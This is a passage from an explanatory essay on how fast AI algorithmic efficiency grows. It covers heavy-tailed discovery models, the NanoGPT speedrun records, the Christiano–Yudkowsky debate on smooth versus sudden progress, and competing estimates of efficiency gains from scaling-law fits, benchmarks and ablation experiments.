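Several years of steady growth are therefore strong evidence against the last case. They are much weaker evidence about whether twenty or two hundred discoveries arrived each year. They also can't show whether progress is continuous, because annual growth usually stays between about 2.3-fold and 3.8-fold even in the first case, where all progress comes from separate discoveries.

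In the model, discoveries arrive independently. If one discovery opens the way to several others, they come in clusters and the curve is rougher than the formula predicts. Slow adoption makes the curve smoother. A new design often starts out worse than the mature one it will replace, as early cars did compared with horses, and people switch when it becomes slightly better. The performance of the best available technology may therefore barely jump, even when the idea behind the new design is completely new.

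### When a few gains are far larger than the rest

All discoveries in each row of the table are the same size, but real gains vary. Their distribution has a heavy tail if rare, very large gains make up much of the total.

Suppose that twenty gains of 5.6% still arrive each year, but a discovery also multiplies efficiency by 243 once every fifty years on average. These rare discoveries account for 9% of the average growth but 91% of its variance. They raise the relative scatter over five years from 10% to 30%.

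A forecaster would probably not notice these discoveries in the record. Any given decade has an 82% chance of containing none, and the record then shows steady threefold growth with little scatter. But the next five years have about a 10% chance of bringing a jump equal to five years of growth. In general, ten years without a jump rule out, with 95% confidence, only jumps that happen more often than about once every three years.

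If the distribution of discovery sizes has heavier tails than this, its variance can be infinite, and the formula for the scatter no longer applies. Adding more discoveries then smooths the curve slowly or not at all, because the largest discovery so far still makes up a large share of the total.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, provides a real series of steps to compare with the model. Competitors train a small language model, with about 124 million parameters, on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its prediction error on a fixed set of web text falls to 3.28, and the fastest time wins. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) sets out the early records and the contest's rules, which forbid changes to the stream of training text. The contest started from a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that took 45 minutes.

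METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, when the record training time was 1.43 minutes. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists later records, including Brunborg's own of 6.7 seconds from October 2026. Over the full 29 months, training became about 400 times as fast.

| Period | New records | Time at the end | Average cut per record |
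|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 20 | 2.93 minutes | 13% |
| January to October 2025 | 20 | 2.35 minutes | 1.2% |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | 36 | 1.43 minutes | 1.4% |
| After March 2026, before the two large jumps | 14 | 67.6 seconds | 1.7% |
| First large jump | 1 | 39.9 seconds | 41% |
| Second large jump, October 2026 | 1 | 6.7 seconds | 83% |

(The average for the second period leaves out about five seconds that the organisers added when they re-timed an existing record, roughly four from new timing rules and one from a newer version of the software.)

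Even the early progress was uneven. Four of the first twenty records account for half of that period's progress, measured in logarithms. One of the four combined a better learning rate (how far each update moves the model's numbers) with a newer way of representing word positions, and cut the time by 30%. Another also cut the time by 30%, by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released software tool.

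Muon, the best-known discovery in the contest, saved less than either. It is a new rule for adjusting the model's numbers during training, and it cut the time by 21%. METR defines a breakthrough as a new research contribution that others adopt widely, and it counts Muon as one because developers later used it to train large models such as Kimi K2. By METR's classification, made with the help of an AI model, "shallow" and "moderate" changes produced about a 21-fold speedup, and deep ideas and breakthroughs multiplied that by only about 1.5.

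The small steps took more work than the list of records shows. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* recounts that the record stayed near three minutes until July 2025, and that sixteen new records then cut it by a fifth, each by 4% or less. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes how a team of Yale students tried dozens of ideas to gain 0.6 seconds. About a third failed at the first test, and most of the rest made training slower or less accurate. The students concluded that adding a component is easier than replacing one, because a replacement has to beat something that experts have tuned for months. Their own record came from an addition of about 15 lines of code.

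*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach's analysis of the contest before the large jumps, attributes almost all of the saved time to fewer operations. The record times up to then are therefore a fair guide to compute-equivalent gains. Gundlach also found that the vast majority of records in a parallel contest for a larger model improved on the last by a modest factor. The same was broadly true of the main contest, where 74 records in a row from the start of 2025 each cut the time by 8.1% or less.

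The next two records cut the time by 41% and 83%. For the 83% cut, Brunborg used the computer's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a huge table of which words follow each short sequence of words in the training text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them, so it doesn't have to memorise phrases that appear only a few times. This record improved the time by a larger factor than all earlier records since the start of 2025 combined.

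The formula for relative scatter gives about 11% for ninety equal gains. The actual gains up to 67.6 seconds were unequal, which raises the scatter to about 22%. Adding the last two of the 92 records raises it to 34%. A forecaster who had estimated the scatter from the first ninety would have been too confident, as the heavy-tailed model predicts.

The last jump still falls well short of the ten-year threshold that AI Impacts uses for a discontinuity. From January 2025 to May 2026 the record improved about 1.8-fold a year, and at that rate a sixfold gain equals about three years of progress.

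The jump also had forerunners, including a record in early 2026 that used a small table of information about pairs of words to cut the time by 5%. The 39.9-second record combined a much larger table of word sequences with at least five other changes. Submitting those changes one at a time would have produced several moderate steps instead of one large one, so the size of a step depends partly on how people choose to publish their work.

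The contest is an imperfect model of AI progress. METR notes that the public record contains only ideas that worked, and that what helps a tiny model may not help a large one. Competitors also optimise for one test, and a table of common phrases may be much more useful for predicting web text than for the abilities AGI would need.

### More discoveries, less progress

A count of discoveries can also mislead in the opposite direction, by accelerating while progress slows. Suppose that the number of discoveries doubles every year but that each one adds less than those of the year before:

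| Year | Discoveries | Gain from each | Growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 30% | 69% |
| 2 | 4 | 12% | 57% |
| 3 | 8 | 4% | 37% |
| 4 | 16 | 1% | 17% |

A forecaster who counts every discovery sees the field accelerating, while one who measures efficiency sees it slowing down. Setting a minimum size for breakthroughs doesn't solve the problem. If only gains above 10% count, the annual counts are 2, 4, 0 and 0, so progress seems to speed up and then stop, when efficiency growth actually declined every year. The forecaster might also be tempted to lower the threshold to keep the count rising.

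The speedrun followed this pattern for a while. In its first eight months, competitors set about 2.5 records a month, and the time fell 15-fold. Between October 2025 and March 2026, they set about seven a month, but the time fell only 1.6-fold. On a log scale, monthly progress dropped by around 70% while the rate of new records almost tripled.

### Should competition make progress smooth?

We can use the model to work out what follows from a given distribution of gains, but not which distribution to expect. In late 2021, MIRI, the research institute Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, published conversations that bear on this question. Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued about whether powerful AI would arrive gradually or in a jump. They focused more on AI's effect on the world than on its training efficiency, but the argument applies to both.

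Christiano based his case for smooth progress on two generalisations. Making a technology much better usually takes a great deal of work, and more people do that work when the rewards are larger. Where many well-funded groups are already searching, they have probably found any valuable improvement that takes little work, so the remaining ones will tend to be small or hard to make. He considered this an extremely strong regularity in large industries such as semiconductors and machine learning.

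On this view, the Wright brothers could surprise people because the first aeroplane had almost no commercial use and few others were trying to build one. By the time aeroplanes were valuable, an industry had formed and was improving them step by step. In the model, competition increases the number of discoveries and cuts off the tail of very large ones. If investors can see that a 243-fold gain is possible, they will pay for the first threefold improvement long before anyone achieves the whole gain.

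Yudkowsky agreed that progress often takes a lot of work, but he argued that Christiano's conclusion needs further premises. One is that the crucial advance costs something like $100 billion, so a small group can't make it alone. Others are that several parties will spend $10 billion first, and that doing so already gets them much of the benefit. He thought that adding core researchers beyond about fifty often doesn't make a group more productive, and that important inventions don't always have predecessors that could do much of the same job.

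Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, developed the point about hidden insights by arguing that investors can compete only for improvements they know how to look for. Even a perfectly efficient market can't price in an undiscovered fact about nature, and how hard it was to build a nuclear bomb depended on physics, not on how much anyone wanted one. He added that human intelligence has already transformed the world once, so we can learn little from the record of steam engines and telescopes about a machine with humanlike abilities.

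Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, gave the historical record more weight. If about one technology in twenty has produced a sudden large effect, he would start from a probability of about 5% for AI and raise it only for a specific reason. For nuclear weapons, "totally new physics" would have been such a reason. He saw no equivalent for AI because he was not convinced that general intelligence differs in kind from what neural networks already do. His disagreement with Yudkowsky thus depends largely on whether AGI will come from improving present systems or from something qualitatively new.

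That November, Yudkowsky pointed to EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned to play Atari games from only 100,000 frames. If true, the result seemed to him to falsify Christiano's view as applied to modern AI. But Christiano's argument allows for large jumps in neglected areas, so whether EfficientZero counts against it depends on how much money and effort had already gone into learning Atari games from so little data.

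The speedrun's last record raises the same difficulty. Dozens of skilled people had searched for improvements for more than two years, and most of them had left the computer's ordinary processors idle. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that a crowd can overlook a large gain. But the competitors mostly wanted recognition, and they invested far less than the billions of dollars that AI companies spend. Christiano's argument therefore implies that jumps should be more common in the contest than in the training of leading models.

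## How fast does algorithmic efficiency grow, and how is it measured?

The worked examples so far have mostly assumed that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, but published estimates vary widely. Anson Ho surveyed the evidence in 2026 for the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, and found estimates whose error bars together run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. If AGI needs a thousand times more effective compute and training compute grows fourfold a year, as in the illustration at the start, AGI is almost five years away at the lowest of these rates and about one year away at the highest.

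Estimating how fast algorithmic efficiency grows requires each model's training compute, capability and release date. Developers often keep training compute secret. Capability is hard to compare across years because new models soon reach top scores on most tests, and those tests can no longer be used to tell them apart. Researchers have two main ways of making estimates from the available data.

### Tracking a fixed level of performance

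The simpler method is to choose a level of performance and find the smallest amount of training compute that had reached it by each date. If that amount fell from 10^24 FLOP in 2023 to 10^23 FLOP in 2025, efficiency grew tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year.

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI applied this method to image recognition in 2020. They took AlexNet's 2012 accuracy as the fixed level, retrained later networks whose code was public, and recorded how much compute each one needed to match it. The most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, an efficiency gain of 1.7-fold a year over about seven years. In the same study, a 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 translation program with 61 times less compute, a gain of nearly fourfold a year, so the rate depended on the task.

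Hernandez and Brown ran the training themselves, so they knew exactly how much compute it used. But their result only measures how much less compute was needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. It doesn't show how much better methods helped the strongest networks of 2019, which were far more accurate than AlexNet.

### Fitting a scaling law with a time term

The other method fits a formula that relates performance to compute and date, using many models at different levels of performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which Anson Ho and colleagues published in 2024, is the founding study of this kind for language models. They collected over 400 models from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. They had all the data they needed for 231 models, released between 2012 and 2023. They measured performance by how well a model predicts text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank,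 an older collection of mostly newspaper text.

They started from a scaling law that treats the size of the model and the amount of training text separately:

error = A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, D is the amount of text, and the other letters are constants. (Such formulas usually include a further constant for the error that no model can remove. The data were too noisy to estimate it, and leaving it out made no practical difference to the results.) They then added time by replacing N and D with "effective" values that grow each year:

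effective N = N × e^(g × years)

effective D = D × e^(h × years)

In the formula, a model from 2022 is equivalent to a larger model from 2014 trained on more text. Fitting the formula to the data gives g and h, the rates at which better methods increase the effective model size and the effective amount of training text.

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so the gain in effective compute is the gain in effective model size multiplied by the gain in effective data. If better methods doubled effective model size every two years and effective data every year, efficiency would grow 2 × 4 = 8-fold in two years. This is three doublings, or one every 8 months.

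The researchers compared about 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one model at a time and checking how well each version predicted the omitted model. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, so efficiency grows about 2.7-fold a year. The 95% interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold growth a year. Pooling the ten versions that predicted best gives a similar central estimate of 7.8 months, but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

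The uncertainty in these intervals compounds over longer periods. By the study's extrapolation, better methods between 2014 and 2023 had the same effect as using about 22,000 times more compute. The ends of the 95% interval would imply about 190 times and 17 million times. No pair of models in the data directly shows even a 10,000-fold reduction in compute, because nobody in 2014 trained a language model with enough compute to make the comparison possible.

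Physical training compute grew about a million-fold over the same nine years. On a logarithmic scale, extra compute therefore accounts for a little under 60% of the growth in effective compute, and better methods account for the rest. The researchers also analyzed the fall in prediction error using Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. They attributed 60–95% of the fall to larger models and datasets, and 5–40% to algorithms.

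The split between gains from newer methods and gains from bigger computers is uncertain because the two arrived together, leaving few cases in which only one changed. The fit also can't show whether newer methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale, because versions of the formula in which progress changes the scaling exponents predicted held-out models almost as well.

The researchers also checked whether the rate had changed by estimating it before and after various cutoff years between 2016 and 2020. Efficiency grew faster after every cutoff, but usually only slightly, and the difference was pronounced only for 2017. This mildly supports extrapolating a steady trend, although the test was too weak to detect a moderate change.

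### Estimates since 2025

The 2024 study covered only pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability by test scores instead. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by fitting this formula to 1,324 scores:

score = σ(a × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is now the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. This lets us compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

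To separate compute from better methods, the researchers assumed that capability depends on training compute F as follows:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k measures how much capability extra compute buys, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. They calculated the rate of progress in three steps:

1. Estimate k from families of models that share the same methods and data but differ in compute. Three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models each, gave an average k of 0.168.
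2. Use k to calculate b for other models, and measure how fast b rises among the most capable ones. It rose by 0.297 a year.
3. Convert that rise into compute. The result is e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

The last step makes the answer very sensitive to k, which is estimated from only twelve models. Using Llama 2 alone gives an estimate of fourfold a year, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives twentyfold, and the researchers don't know why the two differ so much. Across the three families, the intervals run from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. When the researchers repeated the calculation with the models that had the highest b at each date, instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

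The most capable models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. Better methods alone would have added about 0.3 units, or slightly more than half of that growth. But the range for the contribution of methods is 0.1 to 0.5 units, so their share could have been anywhere from about a fifth to nine-tenths. In the 2024 study, methods contributed about two-fifths of the growth in effective compute.

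MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) returned to the simpler method and found much faster progress. It used models from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute, and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages ten benchmarks. For each of several index scores, it drew a line through the models that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. On the median line, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year. An average weighted by the researcher's judgement gave a fall of almost 60-fold a year.

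The individual lines varied enormously, and one implied a 30,000-fold improvement per year. Some were based on only two or three models. The method also selects for errors, because if a database understates a model's compute, that model becomes the record holder and sets the slope. An early version of the analysis gave about 200-fold a year until the researcher corrected some wrong entries. Overall, the researcher expected a 20-fold improvement over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

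Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba make fast catch-up more believable. A Qwen3 model outperformed a Qwen2.5 model from seven and a half months earlier with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a 40-fold gain in training efficiency per year. The Qwen3 model also reasoned at length before answering, so it took more compute to run, which offset part of the saving in training.

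In 2026, Anson Ho's best guess was that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. He included all training compute, not just pretraining, and wrote that his estimate might change from day to day.

| Estimate | Models | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image networks, 2012–2019 | Compute to match AlexNet | 1.7-fold | Not given here |
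| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | Text prediction after pretraining | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | Language models without distilled ones | Scores on many benchmarks | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, best methods | The same | The same | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
| MIRI | Language models, 2023–2025 | Least compute to reach a given index score | 16-fold or 60-fold | 2 to 200 around an overall guess of 20 |
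| Anson Ho's guess | Judgement from the literature | All training compute | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the gap comes from the difference between progress at the frontier and catch-up. The frontier rate measures how much improved methods help the developer about to train the most capable model yet. The catch-up rate measures how much less compute others need to repeat an achievement. Catching up is easier because followers know the goal is possible, may know how the leader reached it, and can often use the leader's model to train their own.

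Distillation means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. The student's total excludes the compute used to train the teacher, so Ho and colleagues removed the distilled models they could identify. The MIRI study kept them because developers will normally have earlier models to learn from.

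The frontier rate is the right one for predicting when AGI arrives, because a company training the first AGI will have no AGI to distil. Multiplying the 60-fold catch-up rate by the growth in training compute would give a date that is much too early. The catch-up rate is more useful for predicting how soon a smaller company could build its own AGI. Distillation can't explain all of the fast estimates, though, since the sixfold figure comes from data that leave out known distilled models.

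The studies also cover different stages of training. Measuring text prediction after pretraining misses whatever a model gains from later reinforcement learning, including the gains of reasoning models. Benchmark scores include those gains, but the compute figures paired with them mostly cover pretraining alone. The MIRI study also scored reasoning models at their highest effort, so it attributes to more efficient training some gains that come from the compute these models use when answering.

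Choosing newer benchmarks tends to make progress look faster. Few developers in 2023 trained their models to use software tools, so those models score low on an index full of tasks that require them. Developers may also tune new models to popular tests without improving them as much at other work. On MMLU, an older set of multiple-choice exam questions, OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b did much better than GPT-3 with about the same training compute. Anson Ho calculates from this that progress was two- to fivefold a year, less than his overall guess.

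Even a laboratory with perfect records of its own training has to choose a scale at which to compare methods, and the measured efficiency gain can depend on that choice. Tom Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives a made-up example. A company trains a model on 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one on 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Its scaling curves show that the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the efficiency gain is 10^26 / (3 × 10^25), or about 3.3. If the company instead trained a model on 10^25 FLOP with the 2026 methods, and the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match it, the gain would be 2.5.

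The numbers differ because some improvements help large training runs more than small ones. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold annual gains inside AI companies refer to the first calculation. Its result, 3.3, is also the figure to multiply by the threefold growth in training compute, since 3 × 3.3 gives the full tenfold increase in effective compute and 3 × 2.5 only 7.5. If training compute stopped growing, 2.5 would be the better guide.

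### Do all laboratories have the same methods?

The economist Parker Whitfill has raised an objection to the 2024 study that Anson Ho, one of its lead authors, calls "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The problem arises in the following way:

1. The fitted formula lets the quality of algorithms and data depend only on the date. It therefore assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time.
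2. When two models from the same date perform differently, the formula attributes the difference to their size and training data.
3. In reality, some laboratories have better methods than others. If those with less compute have better methods, their models perform almost as well as the larger ones, and the formula underestimates how much compute helps.
4. As compute grows over the years, the formula then credits it with too little of the improvement. It credits the remainder to the passage of time, and so overestimates progress in methods.

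An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose ten times more compute adds 10 points on some test. Laboratory A uses ten times more compute than laboratory B, but B's better methods are worth 4 points, so A leads by only 6. A researcher who assumes that both laboratories use equally good methods concludes that a tenfold increase in compute adds 6 points. The next year, A uses ten times more compute again and scores 12 points higher. Compute contributed 10 of these points and better methods 2, so the true efficiency gain is 10^(2/10), or about 1.6-fold. The researcher credits compute with only 6 points and better methods with the other 6, and calculates a gain of 10^(6/6), or tenfold.

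The bias reverses if the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods. By Whitfill's argument, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 study found. The halving time would then be over six years instead of 8.4 months, and efficiency would grow only about 12% a year. The study's 95% interval doesn't account for this bias, because it allows for noise in the data but is calculated on the assumption that all laboratories have equally good methods.

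*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* partly avoids the problem, because each estimate of k compares models that a single developer built with the same methods. This restriction leaves it with only twelve models.

### Similar numbers for different things

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) examines three estimates that appear to agree but don't all measure the same cost. The 2024 study's halving time of about 8 months and Amodei's 2025 guess of fourfold annual progress, which implies 6 months, both concern the cost of training a model. A study of AI prices by Hans Gundlach and colleagues concerns the cost of running one, and found roughly threefold progress a year, or a halving about every 7½ months. Byrnes thinks the fall in running costs comes mainly from distilling ever-better large models into small ones.

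He doubts both training figures. Drawing on experiments by Gundlach's group, he argues that the 2024 result mostly reflects older discoveries whose benefits grew as training runs got larger. He suspects that Amodei's figure counts some progress twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical capacity, buys more chips, and finds that connecting them reduces the share to 40%, which its engineers then raise back to 60%. The company could call this a 1.5-fold efficiency gain, but multiplying that gain by the growth in compute would count it twice, because the growth in compute already treats the new chips as if the share had never fallen.

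Byrnes estimates that changes to the core learning method have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the Transformer and one correction to how developers balance model size against data. He checks this against nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's program, which matches GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. That means the cost halved about every nine months, which again appears to confirm the familiar rate.

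Byrnes divides the 600-fold improvement into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for better use of the hardware and 8 for better training data. Removing the factor for cheaper hardware leaves a 100-fold improvement, or 1.9-fold a year. The split is only a guess that fits the total, and Byrnes says he wrote the post quickly and has never trained a language model. But his example shows that a cost trend can match an efficiency trend even when it includes cheaper chips, which a forecaster has already counted elsewhere.

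### What if the compute estimates are wrong?

All outside estimates for recent models depend on training compute figures that developers rarely confirm. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and that public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. He also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years.

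backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this limit covers all of training, including reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov points out in reply that the limit applies only to "most" models, so the largest may have exceeded it. Outsiders can't use the limit to calculate a new growth rate because Anthropic hasn't given a figure for each model.

The disclosure is also relevant to Whitfill's objection. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. Anthropic can't see its competitors' records, but if it is right, a formula that assumes all developers use equally efficient methods will give the wrong trend.

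Kaplan's figures also show how much the choice of measure matters. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from June 2024 to February 2025, had almost identical prediction errors after pretraining, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), so a study based on text prediction would have recorded almost no progress. But their scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index rose from 130 to 140.5.

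If outsiders overestimate how fast training compute has grown, they underestimate how fast methods have improved. Suppose effective compute, as inferred from test scores, rose 400-fold over two years. A forecaster who believes training compute grew 16-fold (fourfold a year) attributes the remaining 25-fold gain (fivefold a year) to better methods. If training compute actually grew only fourfold (twofold a year), better methods contributed a 100-fold gain (tenfold a year).

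Both versions give twentyfold growth in effective compute a year, so a forecast that extends the total is the same under either, as long as training compute and algorithmic efficiency both stay on trend. If training runs stop growing, effective compute would grow fivefold a year in the first version and tenfold in the second. Kaplan's account therefore weakens the case for forecasting a sharp slowdown once companies can't afford larger training runs. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP.

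A shortage of chips could still slow the growth in efficiency. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The training compute of released models does not include most of this use. A forecaster who tracks only the largest training runs could therefore miss the source of recent progress and the first signs that it is slowing.

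## Did past efficiency gains come from a few discoveries or many small ones?

A growth rate for algorithmic efficiency doesn't show whether a few discoveries or many small improvements produced it. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Anson Ho's team gave an early statistical answer. They took the formula they had fitted to models from 2012 to 2023 and added a term that lowers the predicted error by a fixed percentage if a model is a Transformer. Their data included 103 Transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks such as the LSTM. They estimated the reduction in error at 4.6%.

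Converting this into compute gave the team the 7.2-fold gain quoted earlier. Logarithms allow a comparison with their extrapolated total of 22,000-fold:

ln 7.2 / ln 22,000 = 1.97 / 10.00 ≈ 20%

The Transformer therefore accounts for about a fifth of the gains, or nearly two years of progress at the average rate. The rest came from other methods and better data.

These figures come from the March 2024 version of *Algorithmic progress in language models*. In the NeurIPS version from later that year, the gain is 9.6-fold, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5, and the Transformer's share is 23%. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a much larger estimate, 60-fold, to Ho's team, but neither version contains it. The mistake probably comes from Hernandez and Brown's 61-fold gain in translation, which both versions mention. That figure compares two complete systems on one test, so it includes whatever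 else improved between 2014 and 2017, whereas Ho's team tried to separate the Transformer's effect from general progress over time.

Their formula also makes the Transformer's gain almost the same at every scale, at 6.6-fold for a model trained on 10^22 FLOP and 7.2-fold at 10^25. The gain barely changes because the formula assumes that the Transformer and the design it is compared with have the same scaling exponents. If the Transformer's advantage grew with compute, the fit would attribute much of that growth to the passage of time, because compute also rose over time. Ho's team warned that recent innovations might bring little or no benefit in much smaller models. They saw no compelling evidence that modern techniques could make a tiny model match a huge one.

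### Removing improvements one at a time

Gundlach's team, based mostly at MIT, looked for the 22,000-fold gain in experiments. They began with ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. In each ablation, they reverted one component to an older version and measured how much efficiency the model lost. To do this, they compared how much compute each version needed to bring its prediction error down to 5.3, a level that every version could reach.

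| Component | Older version | Newer version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the network rescales its internal numbers | After each layer | Before each layer | 1.87 |
| Rule for adjusting the parameters | SGD | AdamW | 1.67 |
| How the model represents word positions | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44 |
| Function applied inside each layer | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Method of rescaling | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09 |
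| Schedule for the size of the adjustments | Several | Several | Under 1.05 |

None of these changes doubled efficiency, and the gains were generally smaller than those reported in the papers that introduced the methods. Later papers that tested the same methods as one baseline among several also tended to find smaller gains. A forecaster who relies on the original papers' figures will therefore overestimate progress.

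Multiplying the separate gains overestimates the combined gain. Gundlach's team built a "retro" Transformer, close to the 2017 original, by reverting four components at once. Multiplying the gains from those components implied that the modern Transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with the 21.7 times implied by multiplying all the separate gains.

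The researchers suggest an analogy with cars. A Model T engine might perform even worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Someone who tested each old part this way and added up the losses would overestimate how much cars had improved.

The size of the shortfall depends on how it is calculated. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves the team fitted to models of many sizes. Individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9 instead, which are still below the products.

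The tested changes therefore explain less than a tenfold gain in small models. Gundlach's team estimated from other papers that innovations they hadn't tested contribute less than another tenfold gain. Together, these explain less than a 100-fold gain, which leaves a gain of more than 200-fold unexplained.

### Training both designs at many sizes

The missing gain might appear only in larger models. To test this, the team trained LSTMs and Transformers on the same web text at a range of sizes, from about 1.6 million parameters up to 20 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the Transformers. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design and left out dropout, a standard LSTM technique, because it was hurting the LSTMs' performance.

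They took 1.9 as the error that no model can remove and fitted a scaling law to the rest. The fits produced the exponents given earlier, 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.089 and 0.093 for the two Transformers. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach an error of 5.3, and about 25 times as much to reach 4.4.

Other changes had much less effect on the exponent. Switching between SGD and AdamW left it nearly the same, and an LSTM with two layers did worse than one with a single layer. Earlier research is mixed. A 2021 study by Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol also found a larger exponent for Transformers than for LSTMs in speech models, while a 2022 study of translation found little difference between several designs, including a Transformer-LSTM hybrid.

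### Correcting the balance between model size and data

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between training a larger model and training a smaller one on more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, then at OpenAI, and his colleagues advised putting most additional compute into model size. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow at the same rate, a rule named after their model, Chinchilla.

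The two rules differ more as compute grows. With 100 times more compute, a developer following Kaplan's rule makes the model about 29 times larger and trains it on 3.5 times more text, while one following the Chinchilla rule increases both tenfold. Later researchers traced the error in Kaplan's rule to small test models, incomplete parameter counts, and a fixed-length warm-up period at the start of training.

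Gundlach's team used Chinchilla's published scaling law to calculate how much compute the error wasted, without training any models. By their formula, switching rules gives a gain of about 1.2-fold at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7-fold at the scale they use for 2023, and 9-fold at 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Ho's team had estimated a gain of only two- to fourfold for the largest models of their time.

The correction is awkward to count as a breakthrough. It clearly saved compute, but much of the saving came from developers no longer following a mistaken rule from two years earlier.

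### Rebuilding the total

To estimate gains at the frontier, the researchers extended their fitted curves far beyond the scale of the models they had trained. They used the trend in the training compute of notable models, which reaches 2 × 10^23 FLOP in 2025, implying roughly 10^22 in 2023. They also included mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and activate only a few for each word. They estimated from other papers that this design doubles efficiency.

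| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts | 2 | 9% |
| Other changes since 2017 | About 1.3 | 3% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

Two changes account for 88% of the total. The Transformer alone accounts for 59% of the 22,000-fold gain on a log scale, about three times the share that Ho's team gave it. The estimated total has halved from an earlier 6,930, which the 2026 conference abstract by Gundlach and colleagues still gives, but the share from scale-dependent improvements has stayed close to 90%.

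The reconstruction is still 6.5 times too small to explain a 22,000-fold gain. Better data, better ways of dividing text into pieces and many small, untested improvements could account for some of the difference. Or the 22,000-fold estimate could be too high, as Parker Whitfill argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025).

His ninefold correction is probably too large, though. Dividing the growth rate by nine reduces a 22,000-fold gain to about threefold (22,000^(1/9)), but the experiments found a 7.9-fold gain even in tiny models. A much smaller bias would explain the discrepancy, because the totals match if the true growth rate was 19% lower than estimated.

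### How one discovery produces a smooth trend

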